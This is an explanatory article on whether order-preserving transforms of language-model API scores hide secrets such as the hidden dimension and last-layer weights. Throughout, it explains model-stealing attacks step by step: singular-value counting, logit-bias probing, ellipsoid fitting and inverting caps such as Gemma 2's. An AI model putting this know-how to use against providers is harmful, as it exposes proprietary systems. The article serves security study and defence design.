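# Do order-preserving transforms of model outputs protect hidden information?

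## Model outputs, hidden information and order-preserving transforms

Companies that sell access to a large language model usually keep the model itself secret. Customers send text to an API (a programming interface on the company's servers) and get text back, sometimes with numerical scores for the words the model could have produced next. These scores are useful to developers, but they reveal more than the companies intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the scores to work out the internal width of several OpenAI models and the entire last layer of two.

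One proposed protection is to pass the scores through an increasing function. This keeps the scores in the same order but changes their values, which disrupts the numerical pattern that the attack relies on. Whether this protects anything depends on what the attacker wants, how much the attacker knows about the function, and whether the provider also rounds the scores or adds noise to them.

### From hidden state to scores

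A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each prompt the network computes a hidden state g, a list of h numbers, and h is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies g by a table of weights W, the unembedding matrix, which has one row of h weights for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

z = Wg

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per token. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the hidden state by that token's row of W, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

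Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V))

APIs that return scores usually return logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the logprob of token i is its logit z_i minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. That sum is the same for every token, so a vector of logprobs is the vector of logits shifted by a constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

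The vocabulary size V is far larger than the hidden dimension h. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The smallest of those LLaMA models computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so it can't produce every possible set of 32,000 logits. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives a theorem that every logit vector lies in an h-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space. Similarly, each point on a flat sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet.

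Yang, Dai and colleagues made this observation before the attacks, in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), out of concern for model quality rather than secrecy. They suspected that the true next-word statistics of a language form a table too complex for a model of this shape to express. They also showed that adding a constant to each prompt's scores changes the number of independent directions by at most one. Finlayson and colleagues remove this possible extra direction by subtracting the average logprob from each vector, which puts the results back in a space of at most h dimensions.

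For example, in a toy model with h = 2 and four tokens, three prompts have the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

On prompt 1, softmax gives the tokens probabilities of about 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09. The logprobs are −1.44, −3.44, −0.44 and −2.44, which is each logit minus 4.44. In the table, the column for prompt 3 equals the column for prompt 1 minus the column for prompt 2, because the third hidden state is the first minus the second. With h = 2, any third hidden state must be a linear combination of two independent ones. Someone who sees only the logits can notice this relationship between the columns without knowing W or the hidden states.

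### The singular-value attack

A table's rank is its number of independent columns. The table above has three columns and rank 2. On a computer, rounding errors would make the third column very slightly independent of the others, so attackers measure rank through singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction in the table. For this table, the singular values are 6.71, 3.87 and 0.

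Carlini and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The attacker sends the model more than h random prompts, collects the full logit vector for each, and stacks the vectors into a matrix Q, the logit matrix. The attacker then computes the singular values of Q, sorts them from largest to smallest, and divides each by the next to find the largest drop. The number of values before that drop is the estimate of h, because the values after it come from numerical imprecision. The attacker doesn't know h in advance but can keep adding prompts until the number of sizeable singular values stops growing. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stops at 2,048. The attacker doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, because those for any set of tokens somewhat larger than h will generally do.

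The procedure relies on the fact that Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states. A product can't have higher rank than either factor, so the rank of Q is at most h, and it equals h if W and H both have rank h. Carlini and colleagues argue that W and H very rarely fall short of rank h, since the hidden states or the columns of W would all have to happen to lie in a smaller subspace. The exception they found was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but gave a count of 757, because the other eleven are barely detectable at ordinary precision.

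The same computation yields the last layer, W, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix G. A singular value decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. (V here is a matrix, not the vocabulary size.) The first h columns of UΣ equal WG. The toy case needs no decomposition because the columns for prompts 1 and 2, set side by side, are already W times the 2-by-2 matrix of the first two hidden states.

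The attacker cannot determine G. In the toy model, halving the first column of W and doubling the first number in every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that for the common transformer designs, a different last layer can always produce identical outputs. In models with normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state, the proof covers only rotations and reflections of the hidden space, so an attacker could in principle narrow W down further than "up to any G". Carlini and colleagues found no efficient way to do this.

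All this assumes that the attacker sees complete logit vectors, but commercial APIs show a handful of top logprobs at most. Carlini and colleagues recover the rest using logit bias, an API option that lets a customer add a chosen number to a token's logit. The attacker adds a large bias to move an obscure token into the top few, reads its score, and subtracts the bias. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this method recovers the differences between logits but not their common level. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that the common level can also leak through rounding when the computer adds the bias.

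### What an attacker may want

The hidden dimension is the least an attacker stands to learn, but it often indicates the model's total size, which companies rarely publish. Recovering W reveals more, though W is still a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to use it to recover the layers beneath.

Most people who speak of stealing a model mean copying what it does. The attacker sends many prompts, keeps the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes this as functionality extraction, along with the recovery of parameters and architecture, and treats training data and secret prompts as separate targets. A model may have memorised parts of its training data and will sometimes repeat them if given the right prompt. The secret prompt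 is the set of standing instructions that a company places before the customer's text. It can take a lot of work to write, and competitors might want it.

Scores can also reveal facts about a particular input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports experiments with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's top scores. Given about as many scores as some commercial APIs return, the probes did better than chance at predicting many attributes not requested in the query.

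An attacker who wants h or W needs the scores from many prompts to obey one linear relation, and a small distortion in the right place can break it. An attacker who wants to copy behaviour may not need scores at all, because a second model can learn from the text alone. Carlini and colleagues similarly distinguish accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on some range of tasks, from fidelity, where it gives the same output on every input. Fidelity attacks, including their own, are much more sensitive to changes in the scores.

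### Kinds of transform

The simplest order-preserving, or monotone, transform applies one strictly increasing function f to each score separately, so if z_i is greater than z_j, then f(z_i) is greater than f(z_j). Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, define a wider class, in which a token's new score may depend on all the old scores, provided that the transform preserves every inequality and every tie. They wanted to correct overconfidence in image classifiers and similar networks without changing any predictions, and they point out that a correction keeps the top-k predictions if and only if it belongs to this class. Softmax belongs to the class, as does temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number. An API that returns probabilities instead of logits is therefore already using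 an order-preserving transform, and the attack above still works easily against it.

A transform is invertible if one can compute the input from the exact output. Neither invertibility nor order preservation implies the other. Rounding to whole numbers preserves order in the weak sense, since it can create ties but never reverses an order, yet it loses the difference between 1.9 and 2.3 by sending both to 2. Softmax preserves strict order but still loses some information, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same. Replacing each logit with its rank loses everything except the order. A rotation is invertible but can change the order. For example, a quarter turn takes the pair (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which reverses the order, and a quarter turn back restores the original pair. Rotating every logit vector in the same way also leaves the singular values unchanged, so as a defence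 it would scramble the ranking and conceal nothing about h.

An order-preserving transform is guaranteed to be invertible when it applies a strictly increasing function to each score separately, which is the case most relevant here. Such a function never sends two different inputs to the same output, so anyone who knows the function can undo it given the exact outputs.

What the attacker knows about the transform therefore matters. The transform may be public, because the provider documents it or because it is easy to guess. It may be secret but fixed, with one unknown function for all prompts. Or it may be secret and vary with the prompt. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) explains why a defender would vary it. Its examples use noise added to the logits, which can disturb the order, but the reasoning also applies to increasing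 functions. If the provider adds the same secret vector to every prompt's logits, the rank of the logit matrix changes by at most one. If the provider draws fresh noise for every query, the attacker can repeat each query and average the noise away. Boyle and colleagues therefore compute the noise from the hidden state with a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise and different prompts get unrelated noise. They don't compute it from the last few tokens of the prompt, as some text-watermarking schemes do, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens and get identical noise.

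The transform's place in the pipeline also matters. A provider can let the model choose its next token from the true logits and disguise only the reported scores, which leaves the generated text unchanged. But if customers can still add logit bias to the true logits, an attacker can ignore the reported scores, raise the bias on one token until it just overtakes the most likely token, and infer the gap between their original logits from the bias needed. Carlini and colleagues describe attacks of this sort that use no scores but need more queries.

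The provider can instead transform the logits before sampling, as Boyle and colleagues do with their perturbations. This also changes the text, unless the API always picks the top token. Suppose the provider cubes the toy model's logits on prompt 1, so that (3, 1, 4, 2) becomes (27, 1, 64, 8). The order stays the same, but token C, which had a probability of 0.64, is now sampled almost every time. Transforming the logits also may not stop an attacker who uses the logit bias. If the API adds the bias before it applies an order-preserving function, the amount of bias one token needs to overtake another doesn't change.

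### For and against the defence

Order-preserving transforms are appealing partly because many customers need only the order of a model's outputs. The order is enough to pick the most likely token, list the ten best candidates or answer a multiple-choice question. Boyle and colleagues tried softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), which is almost flat for very negative numbers and almost straight for large positive ones. When they applied it to the logits of the open model Mistral-7B, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged at 57.78 per cent, even though the probabilities changed a lot. Customers who need meaningful probabilities, or who sample from them, are worse off.

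Nonlinear transforms can also break the low-rank pattern. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) explains why softmax doesn't. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so logprobs are logits plus a constant and contain at most one extra direction. Most other nonlinear functions have no such cancellation, and the number of independent directions can grow a lot. Cubing every entry in the toy table changes the singular values from 6.71, 3.87 and 0 to 74.7, 28.2 and 10.0. All three columns are now independent, and a fourth prompt would generally bring the rank to 4, the most that four tokens allow. An attacker who counts singular values then learns only how many tokens or prompts are in the table, which reveals nothing about h.

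Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) show in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* that if any function, applied entry by entry, can raise a given matrix to rank K, then some continuous and strictly increasing function can too. Requiring the transform to preserve order therefore doesn't lower the rank a defender can attain. Ganea and colleagues also cite an upper limit on the rank that simple powers can produce, which in the toy model is 3 after squaring and 4 after cubing. For a model with h = 4,096, the limit after squaring is already about 8.4 million, far larger than any vocabulary, so it has no effect in practice. They wanted more expressive models and did not consider an attacker, which leaves open whether a high-rank matrix is safe to publish.

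The argument against using order-preserving transforms as a defence is that an attacker can invert them and recover the original outputs. Taking the cube root of every entry in the cubed table, for example, restores the original table, with its rank of 2. Boyle and colleagues make the same point about softplus, which on its own produces a matrix of high rank but which an attacker can invert. Carlini and colleagues suggest a different defence, which splits the last layer in two and puts a nonlinearity in between. The second layer mixes the transformed values before anyone outside sees them, so nobody can undo the nonlinearity one score at a time. That layer is also very large, since its size grows with the square of the vocabulary, whereas applying a function to each score takes almost no computation.

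Keeping the function secret gives some protection, because an attacker has to know it to run it backwards. But the order of the scores stays visible, and Boyle and colleagues found signs that order alone can reveal h. Real APIs also don't report exact numbers, which limits what an attacker can recover. Softplus turns a logit of −20 into about 0.000000002, so an API that rounds to six decimals would report zero for that logit and every lower one, and an attacker couldn't tell them apart by inverting softplus.

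## Theory: inverting a transform the attacker knows

An attacker who knows an invertible transform can undo it if the API returns exact numbers. Information theory gives a more general version of this result. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let S be a secret, Z the model's scores, and Y = f(Z) the scores after the transform. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on Z can increase the information it carries about S, so I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; Z). If f has an inverse, Z can also be computed from Y, so I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; Y), and the two are equal. This holds whether S is the hidden dimension, the last layer, a secret prompt or a piece of training data.

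A known, invertible transform can protect a secret only if the reported numbers have lost precision, or if extracting the secret takes too much computation. Otherwise the provider has to keep the transform f secret.

Some defences remove information on purpose. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a transform of the logits designed to hinder distillation, the training of a copy on another model's outputs. Using a stand-in student model, the defender adjusts the transform so that the student's training updates point as far as possible from those the original logits would cause. If such a transform reduces the information in the outputs, it can't be invertible.

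### Undoing the common transforms

Subtracting the average logprob, as Finlayson and colleagues do in their 2024 paper, undoes softmax except for the common level of the logits. The name for this operation is the centred log-ratio:

clr(p)_i = log p_i − (log p_1 + … + log p_V) / V

On the toy model's first prompt, the logprobs are −1.44, −3.44, −0.44 and −2.44. Subtracting their mean, −1.94, gives 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The original logits are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and subtracting their mean, 2.5, gives the same four numbers.

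If the provider uses a temperature T, the centred log-ratio returns the centred logits divided by T. An attacker who knows T can multiply by it to recover the centred logits. An attacker who doesn't know T loses very little, because a fixed T scales every singular value by the same factor, so the drop still comes after the h-th value. The attacker can recover W only up to an unknown matrix G anyway, and the factor becomes part of G.

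The inverse of softplus is x = log(eʸ − 1). Large positive logits are easy to recover, but at a logit of −9 the slope of softplus is only about 0.00012, so inverting the function multiplies any error in the output by about 8,000. If the API rounds softplus outputs to four decimals, it returns 0.0001 for every logit between about −9.9 and −8.8 and zero for every lower one. Noise can do more damage than rounding, since in tests by Boyle and colleagues it pushed some softplus outputs below zero, where the inverse is undefined.

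An attacker can sometimes avoid the region where precision is poor. If the API adds logit bias before it applies softplus, a bias of 20 moves a logit of −15 up to 5, where the attacker can read it accurately and then subtract the 20. The attacker also needs only somewhat more than h tokens, so they can choose ones whose logits are rarely very low.

### The cap in Gemma 2

Some models already pass their logits through a curved increasing function. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on Google's open model of that name, gives the function for the final layer as

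y = 30 tanh(z/30)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so the capped logits stay between −30 and 30. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes another small model with a published cap, 23σ((z + 5)/7.5), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. This cap is meant to make training more stable, not to hide anything.

Both caps have simple inverses, z = 15 log((30 + y)/(30 − y)) for Gemma 2 and z = 7.5 log(y/(23 − y)) − 5 for Limite 1B. Neither cap would conceal anything if the numbers were exact, but when they are rounded, how much a cap conceals depends on how flat it is at the logit in question. The error in the recovered logit is the small error in y divided by the cap's slope, which for Gemma 2 is 1 − tanh²(z/30).

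| Original logit | Capped logit | Slope of the cap | Error in recovered logit if y is off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 22.85 | 0.42 | 0.024 |
| 42 | 26.56 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| 90 | 29.85 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The row for 42 is based on a measurement by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they studied how much a model's answer changes when they copy part of its internal state from one input to another. For Gemma 2, they report that the uncapped logits of the answer tokens had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or about 42. They measured this halfway between the internal states for two inputs, so the figure doesn't exactly describe ordinary text. It does suggest that the model's logits reach the curved part of the function, where an attacker loses some precision but can still recover the logit well.

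This changes with coarser number formats such as bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models run in, where neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a server stored the capped logits in bfloat16, every original logit between about 86 and 103 would become 29.875. For an original logit of 42, the recovery error would be at most about 0.3.

### One missing constant per prompt

The inverses above assume that the attacker sees the output of the curved function. If the provider takes ordinary logprobs and applies the function to them, the attacker does see it, and inverting gives the logprobs back. In Gemma 2, however, the cap comes before softmax. The logprob of token i is then

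ℓ_i = f(z_i) − c

where c is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated capped logits. To invert f, the attacker has to add c back, and c is different for every prompt.

A wrong value of c doesn't matter when f is a straight line, since it shifts every logit in the column by the same amount and adds at most one direction to the table. When f is curved, a wrong value shifts the logits by different amounts, so the recovered column generally no longer fits the low-rank pattern. With Gemma 2's cap, for example, setting c too high by 1 raises a recovered logit of 0 by 1.0 and one of 30 by about 2.5.

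That misfit lets the attacker find c. Suppose a provider cubes the toy model's logits before softmax. The first prompt's logits (3, 1, 4, 2) become (27, 1, 64, 8), and the logprobs are −37, −63, 0 and −56 to many decimal places. In this model, token C's logit always equals A's plus B's. An attacker who has learned this relation from other prompts can try values of c, take cube roots, and check whether the recovered logits satisfy it.

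| Guess for c | A | B | C | D | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.96 | 0 | 3.98 | 1.91 | 2.96 |
| 64 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 65 | 3.04 | 1.26 | 4.02 | 2.08 | 4.30 |

Only 64 makes C equal A + B. In a real model, an attacker who knows the subspace has V − h such checks for a single unknown, far more than needed.

An attacker starting from nothing has to find the subspace and the constants together. Counting equations suggests the data would suffice. A table of rank h with V rows and N columns has h(V + N − h) free numbers, while N vectors of logprobs supply N(V − 1) independent ones. For h = 4,096 and V = 32,000, the logprobs outnumber the unknowns once N reaches 4,097 prompts, one more than the hidden dimension. This is a derivation, not a published result, and counting equations doesn't prove that the solution is unique or that anyone can find it quickly. The attacker would have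 to search over thousands of constants at once and could end up with a wrong answer.

The attacker can narrow down c because the capped logits all lie between −30 and 30. If one prompt's logprobs run from −45.5 to −0.5, for example, c must be between 15.5 and 30.5.

If the API adds logit bias before the cap, the attacker may not need c. Adding 10 to a logit of 0 raises the capped value by about 9.6, but adding it to a logit of 30 raises the capped value by only about 3.3. The attacker can measure this rise relative to a second token in the same query, which cancels the constant, and use the size of the rise to work out where on the curve the first token started.

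If the API adds the bias after the cap, an attacker could use the rounding leak found by Chen and Gong to find c. Their method recovers the values of two logits, not just their difference, in at most 52 queries, assuming 32-bit arithmetic and a known range for the scores. Those values would be capped logits, and subtracting either token's logprob from its capped logit would give c.

The attacker might also estimate h without inverting the transform. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation*, a study of how the last layer slows training, that the output of any smooth map from an h-dimensional hidden state can change in at most h independent directions at each point. A curved transform can therefore spread the outputs across the whole V-dimensional space, but they still lie on a curved surface of at most h dimensions, like a crumpled sheet of paper filling a box. Counting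 singular values over a cluster of neighbouring outputs can reveal the surface's dimension, which a count over all the outputs would miss.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests this local count on ordinary logits, using only toy models. The count was 62 for a model with h = 64, and 7 to 8 for a second model whose 64-dimensional hidden states carried only eight dimensions of content. The local count can therefore fall far below h. An attacker would also need many prompts with nearly identical hidden states, which may be hard to find when h is in the thousands.

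### The ellipsoid

The singular-value attack leaves W unknown up to any invertible matrix G, which has h² entries. An attacker can narrow this down because almost all current language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer. They usually do this with RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries. This gives every hidden state almost exactly the same length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches and tilts the sphere into an ellipsoid, which contains the logits and lies inside their h-dimensional subspace. The centred logprobs also lie on an ellipsoid, because centring is linear.

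Carlini and colleagues describe how to use this. The attacker first finds the subspace with singular values and writes each output as h coordinates x within it. If the ellipsoid is centred on the origin, every output satisfies

xᵀAx = 1

for one unknown symmetric matrix A. Each output gives one linear equation in the entries of A, so enough outputs determine it. The attacker then factors A as MᵀM. The matrix M turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere, so it undoes all the stretching that W did.

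A rotation or reflection remains unknown, because rotating or reflecting a sphere doesn't change it. As Khilar notes, no statistic of the logits can therefore narrow W down further. This leaves h(h − 1)/2 unknowns instead of h², or about 8.4 million instead of 16.8 million for h = 4,096.

Carlini and colleagues did this on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tried it on a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They found that the earlier fitting method sometimes returned a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid, so they switched to a method that can only return ellipsoids. The recovered values closely matched the true ones but were slightly too small, because the normalisation formula contains a small constant that leaves hidden states just inside the sphere.

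The number of queries the attacker needs grows very quickly with model size. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown numbers, counting its centre, so the attacker needs at least that many outputs. For h = 4,096 this is about 8.4 million, whereas the singular-value attack needs slightly more than 4,096. If the API shows a few logprobs at a time, the attacker needs on the order of h queries for each output. The prompts also have to get longer as the attacker runs out of short ones. Finlayson and colleagues put the total at O(Vh + h³ log h) queries and estimated the price from OpenAI's rates in September 2025.

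| Model | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (estimated upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Fitting the ellipsoid is harder still. It takes O(h⁶) time, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the work by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on ellipsoids of 8 to 256 dimensions, using 64 processors, and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warn against taking the extrapolation too literally, and they can't rule out a faster method. For now, though, the logprobs of a large model contain information about W that takes too long to extract, even without any transform.

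Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this to identify which model produced an output. Every model has its own ellipsoid, and anyone who has the last layer can easily check whether an output lies on it. They projected outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, into one another's subspaces so that the subspace alone couldn't reveal the source. The model that produced an output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it in training.

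They suggest that a provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could settle a dispute over whether the provider's model produced a harmful output. Forging new outputs would require the ellipsoid, although a forger could still piece together genuine outputs saved earlier. They acknowledge that the difficulty of forgery is far below what cryptographers require, and that altering the outputs removes the signature.

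### A transform that hides one secret and not another

Finlayson and colleagues consider temperature in an appendix. A constant temperature shrinks or enlarges the whole ellipsoid. The outputs no longer lie on the original surface, but they are all at the same distance from it, so a verifier can still recognise the model. An attacker fitting an ellipsoid would recover the scaled one and learn W up to a rotation and a single scale factor.

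The result is different if the provider secretly changes the temperature from prompt to prompt, multiplying each prompt's logits by its own random positive number s before applying softmax. This keeps the tokens in order. The logit matrix becomes WHD, where D is a diagonal matrix of the scale factors. Scaling a column doesn't change its direction, so the rank is still h, and the singular-value attack still recovers h, as well as W up to an unknown matrix. In the toy model, doubling the first column gives (6, 2, 8, 4), and C still equals A + B.

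However, the outputs no longer lie on the ellipsoid. Each one lies somewhere on the line from the origin through its old position, and the equation becomes xᵀAx = s², where s is a new unknown for every prompt. If the ellipsoid is centred on the origin, any other centred ellipsoid in the subspace crosses all the same lines, so every candidate for A fits the data equally well. More queries with new prompts don't help unless the attacker knows something about how the hidden states or the scale factors are distributed. If s only varied between 0.95 and 1.05, the outputs would form a thin shell, and an approximate fit might still work.

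A random scale also hides which kind of normalisation the model uses. LayerNorm, the main alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries before rescaling, which confines the hidden states to an (h − 1)-dimensional plane. A learned offset usually moves this plane away from the origin, so an ordinary singular-value count still gives h. Carlini and colleagues subtract the average output from every output, which moves the plane back through the origin, and the count drops by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. They used this to identify LayerNorm in OpenAI's ada and babbage. Scaling each prompt's output by a different factor moves the outputs off the plane, so the drop should disappear.

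This protection also depends on where the scaling happens and how the provider chooses s. If the provider leaves sampling unchanged and multiplies only the reported logprobs, an attacker with a full vector can find s, because only the correct value makes the underlying probabilities add up to 1. If the API adds logit bias before the scaling, a bias of 10 changes a token's score relative to another's by 10 times s, which reveals s. If the provider draws a new s for every query, the attacker can average it away like fresh noise, so the provider would have to compute s with a secret key, as Boyle and colleagues do with their noise.

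For a large model, hiding the ellipsoid adds little protection because fitting it is already impractical. The provider would also lose the signature, which it could use to prove which outputs came from its model. Hiding the ellipsoid helps a small model more, because an attacker could feasibly fit it.

### Below the last layer

An attacker who knows W up to a rotation can invert it to get the hidden states up to the same rotation. Khilar argues that even a cleverer attack may fail to recover the layer that produced those states, because many different layers produce exactly the same outputs.

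Khilar's example is a toy block with 32 internal units and 64-dimensional inputs that vary in only eight dimensions. The block's first weight matrix has 2,048 entries, and the part that acts on the other 56 dimensions has no effect on the outputs. Khilar could therefore change the matrix in 1,792 independent ways, or 87.5 per cent of the total, without altering any output beyond rounding error. The block's size is also impossible to determine, because adding two units with identical inputs and opposite effects increases the width from 32 to 34 without changing the outputs.

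The 87.5 per cent figure comes from choosing eight dimensions out of 64. If the inputs to a real model's layer vary in all h dimensions, this freedom disappears, and the only ambiguities left for an attacker are the width and a few symmetries, such as the order of the units. Khilar leaves open whether a similar impossibility result holds for realistic models.

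## Theory: what the order of outputs determines when the transform is secret

When the transform is secret, an attacker can't invert it directly, and if it is curved, counting singular values usually fails too. But the attacker can still see the order of the tokens' outputs, which depends on h.

### Why curvature defeats a rank count

An affine function, az + b, raises the rank by at most one. A curved function can raise it far more. In a model with h = 2, squaring a logit gives

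(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)² = w₁²g₁² + 2w₁w₂g₁g₂ + w₂²g₂²

Each original logit is a weighted sum of two numbers that depend on the prompt, g₁ and g₂. Its square is a weighted sum of three, g₁², g₁g₂ and g₂², so the rank can rise to 3. With h hidden numbers there are h(h + 1)/2 such products, and a quadratic with linear and constant terms adds h + 1 more. A polynomial of degree d can raise the rank to C(h + d, d), the number of ways to choose d items from h + d. For h = 4,096 this is about 8.4 million for a quadratic and 11.5 billion for a cubic. Both exceed the vocabulary size, which therefore limits the rank in practice.

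The rank may not get that high. Ganea and colleagues show that some function raises a table to full rank if each token has its own prompt on which its logit differs from every other number in the table. The function returns 1 at those logits and 0 everywhere else, which leaves a single 1 in each row and column for those prompts. This function isn't increasing, but their theorem guarantees that an increasing function can reach the same rank. The proof moves each value by at most a quarter of the smallest gap between values, so their order stays the same. The determinant is a polynomial in these values, so if it is nonzero for at least one set of values, it is also nonzero after some set of small moves.

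However, with changes this small, the extra singular values would be tiny, and an attacker would still see the large drop after the h-th. To hide h, a provider needs the extra singular values to be large, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Ganea and colleagues also prove that squaring the entries of a square table almost always raises it to full rank if its rank is one short, but the logit table of a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and h = 4,096 is short by 27,904.

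Measured rank varies a lot with the output function. *Sigsoftmax* reports the rank, which is the number of independent directions in the logarithms of the outputs, for separately trained language models that each had 400 hidden units and a different output function.

| Output function | Directions, 10,000-word vocabulary | Directions, 33,278-word vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 402 |
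| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1,304 | 463 |
| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 5,465 |

The softmax count is the 400 hidden units plus one direction for a bias term and one for softmax itself. The sigmoid version is also an increasing curve, but it added only 61 directions on the larger vocabulary. This is probably because the logarithm of a sigmoid is almost a straight line for very negative inputs, and most words in a large-vocabulary model have very negative logits. To hide h, a provider therefore needs a function that is clearly curved over the range where most logits fall.

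A strongly curved function doesn't have to make the model worse if the provider trains the model with the function in place. When Ganea and colleagues did this, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on a standard test, from 58.37 to 57.25. On a second dataset, the slope of the learned function ranged from 0.02 to 5.16.

### What the order keeps

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they measure a neuron's activity by the brightness of a fluorescent signal. Brightness rises with activity, but the curve relating the two is unknown. *Using Oriented Matroids to Find Low Rank Structure in Presence of Nonlinearity* (Lienkaemper, 2023) illustrates this by applying exp(x/10) to every entry of a small table.

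| Row | Before: column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | After: column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.01 | 12.40 | 0.08 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 8.52 | −5.56 | 1.17 | 2.34 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.06 | −3.23 | 4.14 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 17.48 | 25.26 | −6.74 | 5.74 | 12.50 | 0.51 |

The original table has singular values of 37.01, 8.94 and 0, so its rank is 2. The transform keeps the entries in the same order but changes the singular values to 14.86, 2.42 and 0.88, so anyone counting the nonzero ones would conclude that the rank is 3.

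Lienkaemper uses three kinds of rank that depend only on order or sign:

- The underlying rank is the lowest rank of any table that could have produced the observed one through a single increasing function. In the example it is at most 2.
- The monotone rank allows a different increasing function for each column, so it depends only on the order within columns. It can be lower than the underlying rank but never higher.
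- The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with the same pattern of positive and negative entries.

Each column of a logit matrix is a prompt. If the provider applies one fixed function to the raw logits, an attacker can compare scores across prompts, and the relevant measure is the underlying rank. If the function changes between prompts in a way unknown to the attacker, only the order within each prompt is reliable, and the attacker has to use the monotone rank. Neither rank can exceed h, because the true logit matrix is one of the matrices that fit the order. An attacker who could compute either rank would therefore have a lower bound on h.

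### Sweeping past the tokens

Each token's row of W is a point in h-dimensional space, and a prompt's hidden state g is a direction in that space. A hyperplane (the higher-dimensional version of a flat sheet) perpendicular to g meets the tokens in the order of their logits as it moves along g. A different prompt changes only the direction, so every order the model produces comes from the same set of points.

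In the earlier toy model, the tokens are A (1, 0), B (0, 1), C (1, 1) and D (1, −1). Token A lies halfway between C and D, so it comes between them in any sweep direction. Only eight of the 24 possible orders have A between C and D, and each of the eight occurs for some hidden state. If h were 1, only one order and its reverse would be possible. The three prompts in the toy table give three different orders, C-A-D-B, C-B-A-D and D-A-C-B, so an attacker can tell from the orders alone that h is at least 2.

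For larger models, Lienkaemper gives two lower bounds on the monotone rank. Stopping the sweep partway splits the tokens into those above the hyperplane and those below it. Hyperplanes in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in general position in every possible way, but by Radon's theorem they can never do this to d + 2 points. So if the data split some set of k tokens in all 2ᵏ ways, the monotone rank is at least k − 1. Lienkaemper calls the largest bound of this kind the Radon rank.

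The other bound comes from comparing pairs of tokens. For each pair, the attacker writes a plus for each prompt where the first token ranks higher and a minus where it ranks lower. If the pairs produce all 2ᵏ patterns of plus and minus on some set of k prompts, the monotone rank is at least k. Lienkaemper calls this bound the VC rank, after a measure from learning theory.

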